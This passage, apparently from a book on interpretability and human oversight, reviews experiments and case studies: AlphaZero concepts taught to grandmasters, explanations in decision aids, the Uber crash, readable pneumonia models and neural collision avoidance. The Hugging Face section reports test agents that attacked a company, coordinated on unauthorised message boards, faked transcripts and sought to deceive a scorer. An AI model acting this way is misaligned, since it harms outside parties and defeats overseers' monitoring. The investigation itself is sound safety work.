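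## Experiments on whether people can use an explanation of a machine's strategy

An accurate description of a policy makes it transparent only if someone can use the description, for example to predict the next decision, notice a wrong one or learn to decide better. Walter Browne learned to play the queen ending better by studying it for a month, and then beat the table. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted a computer to invent chess concepts that people lacked, but their project ended before they could test whether anyone could learn them. A more recent experiment with AlphaZero tested whether some of the best chess players in the world could learn such concepts.

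### Finding ideas that are missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the activations of one layer. The direction is a list of weights $v$, and $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations $z$. The probes that McGrath and colleagues trained find such directions from labeled positions, but people can't label positions for a concept they don't know, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices between plans instead.

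Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one line of play. The researchers paired that line with one that the search had rated lower, and looked for a direction that separates the two at every step:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior line, and $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values 3 and 1 in the preferred line and 1 and 2 in the inferior one. The direction $(1, 0)$ separates the lines correctly, because 3 is greater than 1, while $(0, 1)$ ranks them the wrong way round. (The inequality needs a margin in practice, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.)

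Minimising the sum sets most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept concise. The problem is also *convex*, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added inferior lines that branch off a few moves later, so that fewer directions would fit by chance.

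The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher and would score about 61 percent against the weaker one, so the disagreements probably involve things the network learned late. They searched two layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', although the positions were about equally varied.

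Most of the directions the researchers found were useless or already familiar, so they put each one through two tests. The first was for *teachability*. For each concept, they collected positions in which its direction separated AlphaZero's plan from an inferior one. They then trained an earlier version of the network on some of these positions. Before this training, the earlier version chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 percent of the collected positions. A concept was teachable if the earlier version then agreed with the finished one more often on the remaining positions. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

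The second test was for *novelty*. The researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 of the original candidates passed both tests.

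The novelty test compares games, so it cannot show that no one has thought of an idea before. A grandmaster may know of a plan but never play it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly a matter of judgment, because almost any new chess idea has something in common with an old one.

### What four grandmasters learned

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept.

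| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. (The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

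In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop to e3, the natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provokes a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This takes two moves instead of one, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king so vulnerable that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards, and called a related idea "not natural".

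Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but warn that this description may not capture it fully. The grandmasters therefore seem to have learned to apply something that nobody could state exactly. Because this produced no rule that someone else could read or check, it does not count as extraction. The four grandmasters did get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, at least in positions where the concept applies, since a solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

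The study is too small to support many further conclusions. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and any set of such changes that fits the reported totals has a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which still suggests a real improvement but leaves its size very uncertain.

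The study also had no control group, such as players of similar strength who studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions and then took the same final test. Without one, it is hard to know whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or a general lesson, such as to look harder for quiet moves that seem wrong. The researchers had made this comparison when they taught the earlier version of the network. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, but expect the effect to be smaller in elite players, who look for such moves anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

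The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had already discarded every concept they could not teach to a network, and their pupils were among the people most likely to understand the rest. The pupils still missed more than half of the final puzzles. Less skilled players might need a different kind of lesson, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies.

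### Showing people the whole model

Most people who work with a decision aid get an explanation of its advice but no training. If the model is small enough, the most complete explanation is the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) tested how much seeing the model helps in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results.

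In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had a model that used eight features. In each pair, one group saw the formula with all its numbers, while the other saw only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models' rounded predictions were the same in nearly every case, so any difference between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

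Participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction $m$, and then estimated the price themselves. If $u_m$ is the guess and $u_a$ the estimate, $|m - u_m|$ measures the error in a person's guess, and $|m - u_a|$ measures how far their estimate is from the model's prediction.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without a formula. They would have done better to follow it more, because the model's estimates were more accurate than theirs.

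The researchers invented the last apartment to expose a weakness in the model, which added \$350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it \$700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the formula could have noticed this, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see it. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

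This result is important for the idea of extraction because the explanation was the model's own formula, so it had perfect fidelity. The formula was also short enough to work through by hand, which made it simulatable by Lipton's definition. Participants did simulate the model better, but they became worse at catching its most serious mistake.

The likely reason is that the formula took up their attention. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than similar groups in earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The group with the eight-feature formula, which had the most to read, did worst at predicting the model in the first two experiments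 and also made the least accurate estimates.

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a few dollars, and one odd apartment is a narrow test of error detection. A professional valuer would probably have noticed the bathrooms. But the experiments do show that designers cannot assume a readable model will help people find its faults, and that a simple warning about an unusual case may help more than showing the formula.

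### Explanations and bad advice

Many earlier experiments had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. In one experiment, people looking for fake reviews were right 51.1 percent of the time on their own and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time. In that situation, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will improve their score, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

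Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer.

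On every task, people helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not produce a significant further improvement. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the AI is right on a share $c$ of yes-or-no questions, and a person accepts a share $a_r$ of its right answers and $a_w$ of its wrong ones. The person's accuracy is

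$$A = c\,a_r + (1-c)(1-a_w).$$

If the AI is right 80 percent of the time ($c = 0.8$), a person who accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones is right 82 percent of the time. An explanation that raises these rates to 95 and 70 percent leaves the person's accuracy at 82 percent, so a trial under these conditions would show no harm from the explanation. But if the questions later get harder and the AI is right only 60 percent of the time, the person's accuracy falls to 69 percent with the explanation and 74 percent without it.

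Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce the harm. In a pilot study with 50 people in each group, they also highlighted the words supporting the opposite verdict. This made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but less accurate overall than when they saw only the words supporting the AI's verdict. In the main study, an *adaptive* explanation gave reasons for both answers when the AI was unsure and for one answer when it was confident. It seemed to shift people's reliance in the right direction but did not significantly improve their decisions.

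### Why a faithful explanation can mislead

One of the beer reviews opens with praise and ends with criticism. The model classed it as positive, and the highlighting correctly marked the opening sentence as the main reason. A reader who stopped at that sentence would miss the criticism and agree with the model. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer shows people the evidence that misled the model, which can easily mislead them too.

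An explanation can also be convincing without being faithful. Claude's account of carrying the 1 did not describe its computation, but it was a convincing argument for a correct answer. Persuasiveness is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful or that the answer is right. Asking people how much they trust a system is no better a test. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who had the eight-feature model and no formula, but they did not follow it more closely.

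Researchers have used several other measures, and an explanation can do well on one of them and badly on another.

| Measure | What people do | How a poor explanation could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Accept or reject the system's advice | It could persuade people to accept everything |
| Prediction | Say what the system will do before they see its answer | People who know the right answer can simply give that, if the system is usually right |
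| Error detection | Judge cases in which the researchers know the system is wrong | It could make people suspicious of good advice as well |
| Calibrated reliance | Judge a mixture of right and wrong advice | It would have to make people accept more of the right advice than of the wrong |

The most direct way to test whether people can predict a model's output is to have them work through the model themselves. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes an experiment in which each participant calculated a model's output for one input, and then its output after a change to that input. A refused loan applicant would need the second calculation to find out what would have happened with a higher income. This kind of test is practical only for small models.

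With larger models, people have to predict the answer without calculating it, and they may find that difficult with any explanation. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports an experiment in which 173 people read reviews, guessed what a model would decide about each one, and then edited the text to lower the model's confidence. None of the explanations made their guesses more accurate, but two helped with the editing. One gave the word weights of a simple linear model, and the other gave a general account of which words influence BERT, an early neural language model. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in prediction. Still, people can weaken a model's confidence just by knowing which words push it towards a verdict, but to predict the verdict they also have to weigh those words against all the others.

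Calibrated reliance is the hardest measure to improve with an explanation that is only persuasive. A simple version is $a_r - a_w$, the rate at which people accept right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. In the invented example, the explanation reduced this difference from 40 to 25 percentage points while overall accuracy did not change. Measuring it requires many cases in which the system is wrong, and a good system is rarely wrong. If it errs once in 1,000 decisions, researchers would need about 50,000 ordinary decisions to collect 50 mistakes. They therefore have to choose or construct mistakes, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did, but people may handle constructed mistakes differently from the ones that occur in use.

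### Summaries of a whole strategy

The apartment and review experiments tested explanations of individual predictions, but a person supervising a robot must judge a long series of connected actions, often before they happen. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) proposed showing users how such a system behaves in a small set of well-chosen situations. Their main example is a robot that searches for victims after an earthquake. An operator might need to choose between two such robots, or decide how much to let one do unsupervised, and explanations given after the robot acts would come too late.

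In their design, a program picks the situations to include in a summary, a second part translates them from the system's internal terms into the user's, and an interface lets the user explore further. The summary should be short, cover the situations that matter for the user's purpose, and indicate how likely each one is. Other tools let users ask a robot what it would do in a given situation, but users have to know what to ask.

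Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne offer this as a research proposal and expect summaries to help people form an accurate picture of a system. They also cite earlier findings that people's mental models of machines are incomplete, change over time and are hard to use for predicting behaviour. A summary has to work despite these limits, and the user still has to guess how the system behaves in situations the summary doesn't cover.

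The situations shown in a summary strongly affect what the user believes. A summary could use VIPER's weights to select the situations where a wrong action would do the most harm. But if the network wrongly estimates that an emergency is harmless, the summary will leave it out, and the user will not know to ask about it.

A summary made up entirely of accurate examples can also suggest the wrong strategy. Danesh and colleagues could reduce some Atari policies to fixed sequences of moves. In clips, these policies would seem to react skilfully to the screen, and a viewer would expect them to cope if the game started differently.

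A fair test would ask users to predict the policy's actions in situations not shown in the summary, including new starting points, or to say which of two policies would do better in those situations. It should also include a group that watches the same number of randomly chosen clips, because people may learn a good deal from any clips.

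## Cases in which people supervised or investigated systems they could not read

Researchers decide when the machine will be wrong in an experiment, but nobody controls this in a steel mill or on a public road, so most of the evidence from such settings consists of reports on single cases. A case report can show that a certain failure happens and, if the records are good, how it happened. It cannot show how often the failure happens, because people write up striking failures and nobody counts the days without failures. It also seldom shows whether a more readable system would have prevented the failure.

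### The Hoogovens rolling mill

In the 1970s the Dutch company Hoogovens decided to automate its hot-strip steel mill. Van Emden and Vellino retell the story from Hedley Voysey's 1977 article in *New Scientist*. In such a mill, a hot slab passes through successive sets of rollers that press it into thin sheet. Steel that comes out half as thick comes out about twice as fast, so each set of rollers has to turn faster than the one before. If the speeds are wrong, the whole line may stop, at great cost.

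Operators controlled the speeds at first. The company wanted better performance and had accurate mathematical models of the process, so it handed control to a computer. The results were still unsatisfactory, and the company kept the operators on as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a malfunction.

The operators could not understand what the line did under computer control. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working as intended and more accurately than they could. After they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

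Operators who cannot tell a malfunction from an odd but correct action can either intervene needlessly or miss real malfunctions. Suppose the controller malfunctions on one strip in 200 and always looks odd when it does, but also looks odd on 5 percent of the strips it rolls correctly. In 200 strips, the operators see about eleven odd ones, of which one is a malfunction. Intervening on every odd strip would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, while never intervening would be right for 199 strips but miss every malfunction. To do better, the operators need a way to tell the bad strip from the ten good ones that also look odd.

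Michie thought that programmers who aim only at performance will usually leave supervisors in this position, and he wanted such programs to stay within the human window. Engineers had programmed this controller, and no part of it was learned. They could presumably have explained any line of it, but that did not help an operator who was watching the hot steel pass.

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied process operators, gives a reason to doubt that readable code would have been enough. Designers give a decision to a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. The job itself is also difficult. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs that combine very high responsibility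 with very little to do, so inattention or lack of practice could explain some of the missed interventions at Hoogovens. The story as retold contains no counts of interventions or stoppages, so it is not enough to separate these causes.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A readable model can reveal a fault before anyone uses the system. In the 1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. In *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight kinds of model from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352.

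*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why a project to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying did not use its neural network on patients. On one set of records, the network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Another method in the project produced if–then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with asthma, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

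The rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 percent of asthma patients would die if treated at home and 5 percent die in intensive care, while 11 percent of other patients die. A model trained on records in which asthma patients received intensive care would correctly predict death rates of 5 and 11 percent. If a hospital then used the model to choose whom to send home, it would send asthma patients home first, and their risk would rise to 20 percent. Testing the model on further records would not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. A model that predicted 20 percent for them would get a worse test score.

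The network had learned from the same kind of records and probably contained the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected the asthma pattern once they knew about it, but they could not find out what other patterns of this kind the network contained. They therefore rejected it and chose logistic regression.

The rules came from the records, not from the network's answers, so they were evidence about the data rather than a surrogate for the network. People could read them to find misleading patterns that any model trained on that data might learn. A network can also learn patterns too complicated for a short list of rules, and reading the rules would not reveal those.

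In 2015 Caruana and colleagues applied a newer kind of readable model to pneumonia. It computes the log odds of death as

$$\beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where each $f_i$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, such as risk plotted against age, and the second sum covers a few selected pairs of inputs. The model predicted about as well as the large collections of decision trees they compared it with. It showed lower risk for asthma again, and also for heart disease. A doctor who distrusts one of these effects can correct it and leave the rest of the model alone. But a lower risk looks the same on the graph whether a condition protects patients or gets them treated sooner, so someone who knows how hospitals work has to interpret it.

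Choosing the readable model may have sacrificed less accuracy than the two ranking figures suggest. Cooper and colleagues compared the models on picking out the patients most likely to survive, which is close to the decision about whom to send home. When the models selected between 10 and 60 percent of patients, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Nobody used the network on patients, so the case provides no estimate of how many it would have harmed.

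### What investigators could reconstruct after the Uber crash

In March 2018 a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed how the software had classified her. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, includes a sequence of this kind:

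| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other object | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changing between vehicle and other object | Changing between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
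| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never treated her as someone steadily crossing the road. Its designers also had not planned for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms held back its braking for one second.

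The safety operator's job was another with great responsibility and little to do, and she was looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

The investigators could identify the discarded history and the delay as faults because the software passed named objects from one part to the next, under rules programmers had written. They did not have to know why a learned classifier alternated between "vehicle" and "bicycle", because classifiers make such mistakes and the rest of the system should have handled them.

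An *end-to-end* driving system turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands and may have no such named objects inside it. After a crash, investigators would have the recorded images, the weights and the path the network produced. They could run the network again with the pedestrian erased from the images, which is impossible with a human driver. If the path stayed the same, her presence had made no difference to it. They would still not know whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her and predicted that she would stop.

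Some driving systems are only partly learned. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based planner with a learned one and uses a central check to screen the paths they propose. In benchmark tests, this reduced at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 with either planner alone. An investigator should be able to find out which planner was driving, but if it was the learned one, they would still not know why it proposed that path.

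Other developers have their systems explain their actions in words. According to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*, the British company Wayve trained a model called LINGO-1 on commentary from expert drivers, who explained why they were slowing down or turning as they drove. Such a model learns how drivers justify an action, but its own driving may have other causes, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) notes that in most earlier driving models, the written reasoning is mainly an added explanation rather than a separate step that the controls depend on. In *GridDriver* (2026), a model that produces the path and the explanation together, altering the language influenced the planned path, but the reasoning was not always consistent.

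### Putting named concepts into a learned driver

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) developed a way to put named concepts into a learned planner and tested it on a real car. Their system, CW-Net, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the driverless-car company Motional, and a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It works in three steps:

1. The planner's network condenses the camera and laser data into activations, as it did before.
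2. An added module turns these activations into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses the concepts to choose the path.

Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026), which draws on MIT's own account, reports that the last part of the model can act only through the concepts. A probe might find a concept that has no effect on the car, but here every decision has to pass through the concepts. Kenny therefore calls the explanations "causally faithful". Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another is also much weaker here, because the model with the concepts is the one that drives.

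In one test on a private track, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver reasonably concluded that it had recognised the cyclist. CW-Net's output showed that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency brake stopped the car at the last moment. A driver who knew this would slow down earlier or take over. This was the opposite of the error at Hoogovens, where the operators had mistaken good control for a malfunction.

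In the 2024 version, the concepts were only 54 percent accurate. How poor that is depends on how many concepts the module chose from, since guessing among twenty equally common ones would be right 5 percent of the time. A wrong concept can still be a faithful explanation. When the module missed the cyclist, its output misdescribed the road but accurately showed what the planner was acting on, which exposed the fault. But if the concepts are often wrong while the car drives well, most wrong concepts are harmless, and the driver has to learn which ones matter, which is close to the problem the steel operators had.

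Designs of this kind have a further weakness when the concepts are scores rather than yes-or-no answers, because training can encode other information in the exact values. A score of 0.31 for "close to cyclist" might lead to a different path from 0.32 because the difference encodes a bend in the road. The concept's name would then describe only part of what the score does. Researchers could test for this by rounding the scores and checking whether the car still chooses the same paths.

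Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. The published version tested non-experts on simulations of real events from the streets of Las Vegas, and Infobae reports that the explanations made people better at anticipating what the car would do, both in those simulations and on the track. The three track situations are case reports, so they do not show how often such an explanation would correct a driver's mistake in ordinary traffic.

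### Motives after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. Investigators can have a detailed record of an agent's actions without knowing which agent took them or why.

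The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, and the first explanation of their behavior was that they were trying to pass it. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers. OpenAI had already said that they acted without malicious intent and "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

A month later, three outside investigators came to a different conclusion. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to want information about how the test was scored more than they wanted answers. Their explanation has four steps:

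1. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. For many tasks this was impossible.
2. Within hours, agents that had found a way to exchange messages worked out how to generate the proof without the break-in.
3. From a published paper about the test, they concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating.
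4. They therefore looked for ways to deceive this scorer, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the proof they already had. Without the mistaken belief in step 3, the attack makes little sense. With only Hugging Face's log, an investigator could easily have settled for the theory that the agents were stealing answers. ("Belief" and "motive" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote, as far as it fits what they went on to do.)

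The investigators could reconstruct the belief because they could read what the agents had written. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included chains of thought. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the main message board.

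Messages between agents are useful evidence even if they misreport the sender's computation, because other agents acted on them. The agents wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought. Some tried to falsify the records of their actions, but they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Their chains of thought may still have left out some of that reasoning.

About 700 agents joined the attack, for more than one reason. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research on cheating to be useful and because they tended to help other agents. One agent that assigned work to many others also hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test itself. It seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so its run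 may simply have been over.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed a skilful one. Some of their figures also depend heavily on definitions. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts by a narrow criterion, and about 50 percent did by looser ones. The researchers also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project until they learned that it was an agent's name.

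The greatest difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each contained 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 working years for all 1,300. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 percent of the attackers. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any lies, but they are not confident that they would have.

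They also could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. An obvious test would have been to give copies of that model the same impossible tasks, tell some of them that nobody would check how they got the proof, and see whether those copies still looked for the scorer. Without such a test, the proposed motive explains the records well but remains an inference from them.

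The investigation also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they joined in so readily. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to look for such causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would remove them, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which classifies the behaviour but does not explain it.

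In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI's supervisors missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to the company's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Their messages were in abbreviated but mostly recognisable English, so a supervisor who read them at the time could have learned a good deal about what the agents were doing.

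## How safety-critical systems are approved without a full explanation

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who could study what the agents had already done, regulators have to decide whether to approve a system before it enters service, when nobody has seen most of the situations it will meet. In aviation, for example, regulators have accepted a collision-avoidance policy that consists of a large table of numbers, and engineers have since tried to replace such a table with neural networks.

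### From written rules to a table

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. It follows if–then rules that engineers wrote by hand. Simulations suggest that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots obey. But the rules are hard to revise, because an engineer can read any single rule without being able to foresee what the whole set will do. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that changing a rule or a threshold can affect collision risk and false alarms in ways that are difficult to predict.

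Its successor, ACAS X, stores a score for each possible advisory in each of a finite set of situations. A computer calculates the scores by working backwards from collisions, much as Thompson's program worked backwards from lost chess positions. Unlike chess pieces, pilots can react late and other aircraft can turn unexpectedly, so the calculation averages over what might happen next:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

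Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, with penalties as negative numbers, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that advisory $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. In flight, the system looks up the scores and issues the best advisory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people set the penalty for a collision at 10,000 points and the penalty for an alert at 10. The system calculates the average penalty with and without an alert and chooses the lower one. If the risk of collision is 0.2 percent without an alert and 0.05 percent with one, the average penalty is 20 points without an alert and 15 with one, so the system alerts the pilot. If the risks are 0.1 and 0.02 percent, the average penalties are 10 and 12 points, so it stays silent.

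Engineers can plot parts of the table and work out the reasons behind them. For example, when an intruder is at almost the same altitude, the best policy is sometimes to wait until it is clear whether the intruder will pass above or below. Nobody wrote that rule by hand, but it is easy to understand.

Approving ACAS X did not require a complete list of such reasons. Its developers simulated encounters, using a statistical model built from nine months of American radar data, to estimate how often two aircraft would come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They alternated between testing and adjusting the system for 15 months. For the airliner version, they also flew 279 scripted encounters and then tried the system for nine months across the United States, which showed that it needed further changes. Aircraft in service automatically report every advisory to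 climb or descend, so researchers can look for problems the tests missed.

Katz, Moss and colleagues describe the move from rules to a table as a significant step toward accepting more complex decision systems. They expect machine-learning systems to need new regulatory processes.

### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also issues horizontal advisories, and the table for those was too big for existing aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that it took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores changed smoothly still left 600 million numbers, or more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified computers needed it to be under about 120 megabytes.

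Julian and colleagues tried decision trees of up to 100 megabytes, but these differed from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes. With ordinary training, it reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. Penalizing such errors more heavily raised this to 90 to 94 percent.

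In simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smooth output, which avoids some of the table's errors between grid points. As with the LunarLander tree, a better score does not show that the two policies agree.

In this case, the explicit policy came first and the network was trained to approximate it, which reverses the usual order of extraction. Engineers can therefore check the network's answers against the original policy, a standard that most learned policies lack.

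### Proving a property for every input in a region

Simulated encounters cannot show what a network does in the infinitely many situations between those tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a way to prove statements about whole regions of inputs and tried it on 45 ACAS Xu networks. To prove that a network never gives a certain answer in a region, their program searches the region for an input that produces that answer. If a complete search finds none, the network never gives that answer there.

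Each network has 300 units that compute $\max(0, \text{total})$, so each unit either passes its total on or outputs zero. For any one combination of passing and zero-output units, the program could solve the rest with the *simplex* method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

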